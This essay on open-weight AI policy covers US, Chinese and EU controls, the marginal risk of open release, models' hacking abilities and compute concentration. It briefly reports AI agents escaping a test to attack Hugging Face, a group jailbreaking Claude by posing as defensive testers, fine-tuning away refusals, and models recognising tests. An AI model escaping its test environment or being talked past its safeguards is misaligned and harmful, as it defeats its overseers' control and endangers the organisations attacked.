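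The department had reversed its ban on Fable 5 by the start of July, but by then the administration had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the June order unprecedented. The United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model in use, and the order showed that a government can withdraw a frontier model worldwide within hours.

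This worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell copies. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a deliberate response to Washington. Z.ai could have chosen the date and the advertising for that reason, but it must have trained the model well before the order. Either way, the American government had used its strongest power against developers who kept their weights private, and some foreign customers concluded that a model on their own disks was safer than an American service.

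### The dispute over Kimi K3

American officials could no longer stop the release of Kimi K3's weights once Moonshot had published them in July, so proposals in Washington concerned Chinese developers and the American companies that used their models. Supporters of open models presented them as a matter of national competition. An open letter that month was titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and a bill in Congress is named the Open-Source AI Leadership Act.

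Some parties to this dispute have a commercial interest in it. In July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose first partners included Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Hugging Face. The alliance argues that security teams need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that wider use of open models helps Nvidia sell chips. The security argument may still be right, and Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July attack supports it.

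Anthropic, which sells closed models, has the opposite interest. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Amodei in June endorsed compulsory testing before release, with government power to block unsafe models, similar to the FDA's approval of medicines. Such a rule could be harder on open developers even if it applied equally to everyone. A closed developer can promise regulators to watch for abuse and fix faults after launch, while a developer that publishes its weights has to rely on protections that survive retraining, and few do. Because this difference in risk is real, the heavier burden on open developers would not by itself show that a closed competitor had designed the rule to hurt them.

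Trump's June order did not go that far. Officials had until 1 August to produce the framework for the voluntary cyber reviews. Later that month, in Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy urged the administration to include open-weight models and asked Congress to make risk assessment compulsory and permanent. He argued that a developer's duty to reduce foreseeable harm should not depend on its business decision to publish the weights.

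A voluntary American review is weak mainly because Chinese laboratories have little reason to take part. CAISI can test a Chinese model once its weights are public, but by then it can only warn people. A compulsory review couldn't test Chinese models before release either, unless Beijing cooperated. According to an article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would probably fail to slow China and would send users to Chinese models. This is a good argument against a general American ban, but a weaker one against a test that blocks only the few models with serious new abilities, because most users would still have a domestic alternative.

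### China's draft controls

China has regulated AI services for years. Companies must pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the Chinese public, and more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. These rules target services inside China, so they have done little to stop laboratories from releasing their weights abroad.

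On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 items, 23 of them on AI, to the catalogue of technologies that China bans or restricts for export. In its guide to the revision, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm JT&N counts six AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence.

The proposed bans include AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, military systems or core government systems. China would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in its data law. Models trained on the next category, "important data", would need a licence, even if the data stayed in China. JT&N describes an exception for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the developer also meets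 conditions such as preventing the model from reproducing that data.

Most frontier models would fall under a separate item, which applies to a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which here means weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain abilities at the time of export.

An exporter would need a licence for the core technology of such a model, which ChinaTalk (2026) lists as the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and techniques for training and running it faster. The table shows how the tests apply to two models that laboratories have already published.

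| Test | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Below; the largest Chinese runs took about 2 × 10^25 | Below, for the same reason |
| Two trillion weights | Above, with 2.8 trillion | Below, like every DeepSeek model released by October |
| Global top ten | Met at launch, when it led Arena's coding leaderboard | Possibly met, since heavy use can count |
| Effect on the published weights | Exempt, because they are already public | Exempt, because they are already public |

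ChinaTalk notes that the first test would currently cover no models. Chinese laboratories favour mixture-of-experts designs, which need less training compute. A developer would have to train a model with 40 billion active weights on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, over ten times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B. ChinaTalk found only four Chinese models above the second test's threshold. That test suits Chinese designs better, but a laboratory could avoid it by keeping a model to 1.9 trillion weights.

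The ranking test is harder to avoid and harder to apply. It can rank models on overall performance, particular skills, safety, training efficiency or how often people use them, but the ministries have not named an official ranking. Evaluators often disagree, and a model might fall under the controls by coming tenth on one narrow measure. Because the test uses a model's rank at the time of export, a model that met only this test could drop out of the controls if its developer waited for competitors to overtake it.

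The exemption for public technology matters more than any of the thresholds. It covers technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. ChinaTalk points out that this gives laboratories a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot would still need a licence to hand over restricted technology it had kept private, such as the code used to train Kimi K3.

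The ministries propose an automatic licence for new open releases and promise clearance as soon as the developer files. Shivam reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says it is unclear what this will mean in practice. An official who can approve a filing at once may also be able to delay it. The system would mostly give Beijing advance notice if clearance really is automatic, but if officials examine each filing, they would control releases before publication, the one stage where control works well.

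The draft would also restrict some ways of serving foreign users more than others. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the controls would not apply when customers use a restricted model through an app or online service, but would apply when a company installs the model on infrastructure abroad. A Chinese laboratory might therefore need a full licence to give unpublished weights to one American cloud company, but only an automatic one to publish them for anyone to download. This makes sense if the ministries mainly want to keep valuable technology from passing quietly to foreign competitors, but less sense if they mainly want to prevent misuse.

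### What has changed in China so far

The tests and licences are still proposals. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and JT&N still described the catalogue as a draft two days later. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version by 1 December.

One part took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and must also register exports they had already begun. They must register when they sell a technology abroad, license someone abroad to use it, or let a foreign party take ownership or control of it. The Ministry of Commerce can add other cases. Exporters must identify the recipient, the technology, its intended use and its expected price. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to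 license.

It is unclear how this duty applies to a free download. JT&N counts permission to use a model's weights as licensing, but a laboratory that publishes weights does not know who will download them. ChinaTalk noticed that the form also has a question about exports made without a contract, a question that may be meant for open releases. The proposed easing for open source does not help yet, because it is part of the unfinished catalogue.

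Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after registration began. The model, like Kimi K3, probably has more than two trillion weights. The new system did not prevent the release, whether or not Moonshot registered it.

Other releases changed after the draft appeared. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model and that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release. These decisions are consistent with the proposed controls but are weak evidence that the controls caused them. Alibaba had already kept earlier flagship models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, and it has commercial reasons to do so because it sells cloud services. Z.ai had also carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the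 draft.

Beijing has already shown that it will block a transfer of AI technology. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup that makes AI agents. Manus had moved from China to Singapore, but Chinese officials still reviewed the deal and forced the companies to reverse it. ChinaTalk thinks the new rules would let officials treat a similar sale as an export. If Beijing can undo a purchase by Meta, it could surely stop Moonshot from publishing a model's weights.

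Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that Chinese officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks. He notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also demanded security and control, and thinks the government has not settled how to balance them. Open models bring Chinese companies customers, investors and attention abroad, and put pressure on American competitors' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the government to restrict open models, because it already watches the platforms anyone would need to reach a large audience. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to do so.

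### Europe's exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe, wherever those companies are based. Since August 2025, suppliers of new models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act lifts the first two duties for qualifying open models and excuses their foreign developers from appointing a representative in the European Union. Developers of these models must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary.

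To qualify for the European exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded models whose licences require some commercial users to get separate permission. Kimi K3.1 Pro is free for nearly everyone to download, but its licence terms for large hosting companies would probably disqualify it.

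The lifted duties apply again if a model has "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute, and a developer can argue that its model should not count. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B took about half the compute of the Act's threshold, while the largest Chinese training runs would exceed it.

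Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the models against deliberate attempts to misuse them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. An open developer can test its models before release as well as any other developer, but it can do much less about incidents afterwards, and a duty to protect the weights from theft makes little sense once it has published them.

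The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a supplier up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power to issue such orders for a closed model resembles the one the United States used in June, but an order for an open model would affect only the supplier's own copy and later versions.

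European rules can also lead developers to withhold models from Europeans. Meta refused to license its multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to people and companies based in the European Union. It had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar decision. The files were still easy to obtain, so the restriction mattered mostly to businesses that respected the licence.

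### Capacity and will

The American and Chinese governments can each stop companies on their own territory from publishing new weights, if they are willing to use orders as blunt as the one Anthropic received. American courts might object, but a company would probably obey such an order before challenging it. Neither government can compel the other's developers. The European Union can set conditions on access to its market, which matter most to companies that want to do business there.

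Their willingness to stop open release is harder to judge, because a government that allows today's models may still be prepared to stop a more dangerous one. NTIA explicitly left open the possibility of doing so, and Webster's reading of Beijing is similar. The inevitability argument also gives both governments a reason to wait, because if one stops its own laboratories from publishing, the other's laboratories gain the users.

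So far, the United States and China have responded most strongly to AI's cyberattack abilities. The United States suspended access to two models over a possible way around their cyber safeguards, and China proposes to ban exports of AI that writes certain kinds of malicious code. Restrictions on particular dangerous abilities therefore look more likely than a general ban on open weights. Such restrictions would still let laboratories publish the rest of their work, provided they can remove the dangerous abilities and keep others from training them back in.

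## What good and what harm does open release add?

The American agency NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do. Their benefits should be judged the same way, because closed services could provide many of them.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had already turned this reasoning into a method for judging any kind of misuse. It has six steps:

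1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people can do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk in spite of those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new, perhaps with the help of the same models.
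6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

How much good or harm an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. A model that explains how a virus spreads offers little beyond what is on Wikipedia, but it may offer something beyond a closed service that refuses the question. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that evaluators often struggle to agree on this baseline.

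Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found only one complete analysis. The other six studies may have been right about the danger, but they did not show that open models made it worse. The group of 25 included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open release. Even so, they found a considerable added risk in one of the two cases they worked through, fake sexual images of real people. Forgers had long made these with image editors, but open image models let unskilled people make them on a phone and let anyone adapt a model to a particular victim, and real people had already been harmed.

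In their other case, the automated search for software flaws, they found that the added risk was low. That conclusion needs rechecking because the models have improved so much since 2024.

### An open model that finds software flaws

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

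The threat is that attackers will use such a model to find a software flaw and write a program that exploits it. Intelligence agencies gain little because they have their own experts, and a complete beginner may not know what to do with a flaw. The people most likely to gain are criminal groups with some technical skill, who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm but lack the resources to search millions of lines of code. Zhang wants developers to set out such assumptions before they test a model, by describing the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A criminal group could rent the necessary hardware from a cloud company by the hour. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion weights, which at one byte each fit on a single server with eight H100s.

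These groups were dangerous before GLM-5.3. An attacker needs only one of the many flaws a defender has to worry about. Free programs called fuzzers feed software garbled input until it crashes, and Metasploit, also free, comes with ready-made attacks. Closed models help attackers too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, after telling the model that the work was defensive testing. By August 2026 attackers could also download GLM-5.2.

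Organisations defend themselves in layers, so an intruder who gets past one barrier meets another. Many software companies also pay outsiders to report flaws. Developers of closed models can watch for abuse and ban the accounts responsible, as Anthropic did in the Claude case.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. There is now much stronger evidence that the models can help. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, claims that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws. Z.ai was advertising its own product, but Epoch also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open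 models at hacking.

Tests by two security companies show that a skilled attacker could get much more out of an open model than a beginner could, because the hard part in spring 2026 was knowing where to look. That April, Anthropic presented several flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in important software. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports that small open models recovered much of the same analysis. But according to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, his company, AISLE, had told the models how the flaw worked. Semgrep gave several models the whole file instead, and none found the flaw. They came closer when given only the faulty function, but not reliably. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that the models Semgrep tested included leading closed ones, and that AISLE's researchers concede that writing a working attack might take a model like Mythos. Both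 companies sell security tools and have reason to say that a model alone is not enough, but their results are consistent with each other.

When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public can use those models only with the safeguards on, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an ordinary attacker, the best open model is therefore closer to the best available help than the test scores suggest.

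Defenders can use the lag, which was four to seven months in AISI's tests, to prepare. Anthropic said it offered Mythos first to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could begin securing the most important systems before similar models spread.

A two-month difference in when an open model arrives can matter a lot. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on the day of its release, the software's maintainers publish a fix three months later, and half of the remaining users install it each month. If an equally good open model arrives six months after the closed one, users have had three months to install the fix, and one in eight is still exposed. If it arrives after four months, they have had only one month, and half are still exposed.

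The situation may be worse than this. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can locate it by comparing the old and new versions of the program, and models speed up the comparison. Z.ai's ledger contains an average of nine flaws per project, and volunteers maintain many open-source projects in their spare time. The lag also helps only those defenders who can get the better model.

The 2024 verdict depended on defenders keeping better tools than attackers and investing in using them. The first condition still mostly holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their strongest hacking models. The second holds for some organisations but not others. Anthropic expects defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, when developers will use models to fix code before shipping it, but expects the transition to be difficult.

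On this evidence, GLM-5.3 probably added little danger for a bank that installs updates within days, and more for a small hospital that takes months, so it is no longer safe to assume that the added danger is low in general. Any estimate will be hard to check against real attacks, because the developer has no record of what criminals do with copies they run themselves.

### What users gain

Researchers can study a closed model only through its answers. With the weights, they can observe the internal activity that produces an answer and change it to see what happens. Some of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team requires this access. Other researchers can also repeat an experiment only if the model stays the same. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model used in about a hundred papers, though it then agreed to keep it available to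 researchers. A closed developer could give some researchers its weights, but it would then be deciding who can scrutinize its model.

An open model can also run where the data is, so a hospital or bank need not send its records to another company. A well-documented example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack on the company in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses an unnamed language model, and turned to GLM-5.2 afterwards. Fortune (2026) overstated GLM-5.2's role by reporting that the company had used it to detect the attack, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gave a similar account.

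The attacking agents had left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, and the passwords and keys in the log never left its systems.

Hugging Face did not yet know which model had attacked it. The attackers were OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test and were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack, and it would have made the investigation harder. If closed developers had approved Hugging Face in advance as a trusted customer, their models might have helped, but Hugging Face would still have had to send those developers its credentials. Hugging Face advised defenders to have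 a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and said it was not arguing against safeguards on closed models.

Users can also adapt open models by retraining them, for example to handle a language that the large developers neglect. Some closed developers sell a retraining service, but they decide which methods to allow and can retire the underlying model. But open developers don't see how people use their models, so they have less feedback for improving the next one.

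Another benefit of open release is that no provider can cut off access to the model, and the June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 is good evidence that this matters. A business running an open model on its own hardware could have carried on, and one that rented an open model could have moved to another host and kept the same model. But open models are usually somewhat weaker, and the shutdown was short, so many businesses may reasonably prefer to risk losing access to a closed one.

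Chinese models' 73% share of OpenRouter's tokens is weak evidence that developers are moving towards open models. Many of those models are open-weight, but OpenRouter is a poor sample of AI use. It is built for developers who want to compare models and switch between them, so it attracts people who care about price and choice. A large company that has settled on Claude or GPT usually buys it from the model's developer or a big cloud company, and people who chat with ChatGPT never go through OpenRouter. The figures also leave out people who run open models on their own machines, which could make them understate open use. A single popular application can also change a week's result.

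Cheap models also have a larger share of tokens than of spending. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens in its network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If every Chinese model cost as much as GLM-5.2 and every other model as much as Opus, the Chinese models' 73% share of tokens would be 59% of spending. If every Chinese model instead cost as much as V4-Pro, their share of spending would be less than 4%. Neither figure would show whether customers wanted independence from their provider or just a lower bill.

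### What developers lose

After publishing a model, a developer can no longer monitor, withdraw or repair it, and others can remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps its model closed can add hidden marks to the pictures and text it generates so that others can identify them as AI-generated, but people who run an open model themselves can leave the marks out.

Tse and colleagues worry about accidents too. If thousands of products use the same open model, they may all have the same fault. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to reduce this danger, because people adapt them in different ways and the products become less alike. Both can be right, because adaptation protects against a shared fault only if it changes the faulty part. A company that retrains a model to write better Swahili has probably not changed how it handles malicious files.

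### Testing the worst case

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a published model but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

The team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. It then used reinforcement learning to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. It trained the biology version to search the web, answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions. The team compared both versions with leading open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "high"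 level of danger.

| | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others | Worse on every test, or no better |
| Compared with other open models | Usually the best; 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 on outside tests | No comparison |
| Effect of the extra training | Large on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Small, and within the margin of error |
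| Remaining weakness | Below human experts at correcting laboratory procedures | Solved none of five simulated networks without hints |

The team also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level security puzzles. An attacker can make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add only a little to what people could do in biology, and that conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

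An outside non-profit, SecureBio, worked with OpenAI on some of the biology tests. The comparison with other open models probably overstates the added risk, because OpenAI did not retrain those models in the same way as gpt-oss. But OpenAI used small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Most of the tests used harmless questions that resemble steps in an attack, and a model that answers them well may still be of limited help in a real laboratory.

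The hacking result quickly became outdated. Extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking because its failures were mostly in general skills, such as managing its time and using tools. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of the improvement to later training. If its figures are right, it more than doubled the model's ability to exploit flaws about two months after publishing GLM-5.2. Z.ai knows its own model better than an attacker would, and may have spent more. But the case shows that further training can make a base model much more capable than the version first released, so an attacker may eventually exceed the worst case measured at release.

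Wallace and colleagues warn against judging a release only by the risk it adds. If each of ten successive releases raised the danger by 5% over the one before, each would look acceptable, but together they would raise the danger by 63%. Developers can guard against this by also comparing each model's danger with a fixed limit.

Trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI would be more convincing than exams for models. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early trials, one of them by OpenAI, which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Results from closed models don't transfer directly to open ones. Participants use the model as the developer has set it up, for a limited time, whereas someone with the weights can retrain the model and work with it unobserved for months. A trial of a closed model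 could therefore understate the danger of an open one, or overstate it if the closed model was more capable or came with search tools that users of open models would have to set up themselves.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing texts that could help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms and had a second model judge them, which added less than 1% to the computation required. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of safeguard could withstand. The filtered models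 did no worse on unrelated subjects.

This is a strong result, but the attack used little compute. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly nine hours on one H100. The attacker OpenAI imagined could pay for tens of thousands of times as much compute, though he might struggle to find enough relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

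OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. Before training gpt-oss, it roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction had little effect. This is consistent with O'Brien's result, because O'Brien's team tried to remove all of the relevant texts, while a model that sees half of the documents may still meet most of the facts. The OpenAI comparison is also less well controlled, because gpt-oss and o4-mini may have differed in other ways.

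Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences, but they acknowledge that researchers don't yet know which texts produce which abilities. Filtering should work best for specialised facts that ordinary users never need. Hacking skills are harder to filter out, because a programmer needs the same understanding to repair a flaw as an attacker needs to exploit it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training set of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on hard security problems by only about a tenth.

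### Three policies for release

Some people want developers to publish weights by default, unless there is strong evidence of harm. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, count Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face among the supporters of openness. *Beyond the Binary* objects that the evidence may come too late to undo a release, and that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe. Supporters can reply that the evidence could come from closed models. If those reach a dangerous ability months before open models do, a government has time to suspend the default for that ability. This reply works as long as closed models stay ahead and somebody tests them and has the authority to act on the results.

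*Beyond the Binary* proposes that test results determine how openly a developer may release a model. Tse and colleagues set out such a system with three zones. A developer could publish a model in the green zone after ordinary checks. In the yellow zone, it would release the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, it would suspend the release. They would set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can add protections to an open model after its release.

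The weakness of this approach is its reliance on tests. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Supporters can answer that imperfect tests still catch some dangers, and that developers can leave a margin for error. It is harder to make the judgment independent of the developer. Z.ai helped to write Tse's framework, which cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice, and Z.ai itself decided when the model was ready. It did accept a delay, however, and Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, the framework's other sponsor, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

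Toh and Jain would go further and allow no public weights for frontier systems. They divide AI systems into learning, exploration and frontier tiers. An independent body would judge each system's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and place it in the highest tier that any of these indicates. A moderately capable system could be placed in the frontier tier if it can act for long periods without supervision. Learning models and some exploration models could have open weights, but only approved organisations could use frontier models, through a service that records what they do.

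The June shutdown is the best argument against this proposal, since users of the strongest models would always depend on a provider or government that could cut them off. Toh and Jain can reply that the lower tiers keep most of the benefits of open weights and that approved researchers could still examine frontier models. This is reasonable for most users, but not for a company that needs the strongest model and cannot risk losing access to it.

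The table gives a plausible reading of what each policy would mean for three models.

| Model | Publish by default | Let tests decide | No open weights at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Publish | Publish, because the worst-case tests found little added ability | Unclear, because it came close to o3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Publish at once | Delay, and let security partners test it first | Approved users only |
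| Kimi K3 | Publish at once | Delay, because it completed a simulated attack and its safeguards did not stop it | Approved users only |

Basing release decisions on tests fits the evidence best, because the added risk varies so much from one ability to another. The risk from hacking can also fall over time, because a model that finds thousands of unknown flaws becomes less dangerous as maintainers repair them and users install the fixes. The right precaution may then be a long delay, and its length should depend on how fast defenders work. If maintainers take three months to publish a fix, as in the example above, a two-week delay protects almost nobody.

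## How far do a few firms control compute, data and talent?

People who download open weights still need someone to train the model first, which takes compute, data and skilled staff. A few firms have strong control over compute and weaker control over talent. Their control over data is the hardest to measure and probably the weakest.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

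These figures are estimates. Epoch converts every chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents using its peak speed, which is only a rough guide to how useful the chip is for a particular job. Companies rarely publish how many chips they buy, so Epoch combines analysts' estimates with company accounts and Nvidia's statements that four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Smuggling might add hundreds of thousands of chips, but closing the gap would take millions.

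Companies that train frontier models often rent the chips from other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the compute then in operation. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta probably had less than half of the world total. Much of the rest serves cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram. Epoch calls these figures more tentative than its usual work, mainly because Google and Meta don't say how they divide their chips between their frontier laboratories and other uses.

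Compute is more concentrated among its owners than among frontier developers, but its concentration among developers is growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing at that relative speed, their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% in five. Epoch does not predict this. Once two companies used most of the world's chips, they could grow only as fast as the industry could make more.

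The largest data centres show the same division between owners and users. The power figures in the table cover only the computing equipment. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

| Site | Owner | Main user | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX, which now includes xAI | xAI, with part rented to Anthropic | 946 or 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
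| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW |

Epoch AI has published two figures for Colossus 2. The lower, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), would put New Carlisle first, and the higher is in Epoch's database. According to Epoch, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown almost elevenfold in two years. China has no comparable site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

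The market for the chips themselves is even more concentrated. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip most developers use. That figure leaves out the chips Google designs for itself, which by Epoch's count make up about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Google therefore depends much less on Nvidia than its competitors do.

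### The price of staying in front

In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were expected to spend at least $640 billion on buildings and equipment that year. By October, their own forecasts totaled $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a blogger's quarterly tally (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX's spending of up to $88 billion, for a total of as much as $828 billion.

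Only part of this money buys AI chips. Amazon's total includes its warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Google said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres.

A firm keeps its lead in compute only if it keeps buying chips. If the world's stock of compute triples every year, the chips that existed three years ago make up only 1/27 of today's stock, even if every one of them still works. A firm that stopped buying would lose most of its share within two years. Such growth also helps newcomers with enough money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and by the end of 2025 its two sites in Memphis had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s.

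Very few organisations have enough money, though, and even the largest are running short of cash. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated a record $542.9 billion from their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and put $556.9 billion into capital spending, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. They can borrow or draw on reserves for a while, but they can't keep doubling their spending every year unless AI brings in far more revenue.

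They have also reserved future supply. Fitzgerald quotes Google as reporting $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September for computing equipment, energy and other supplies. Such contracts help suppliers finance new factories and power stations, but smaller buyers may have to wait longer for the output.

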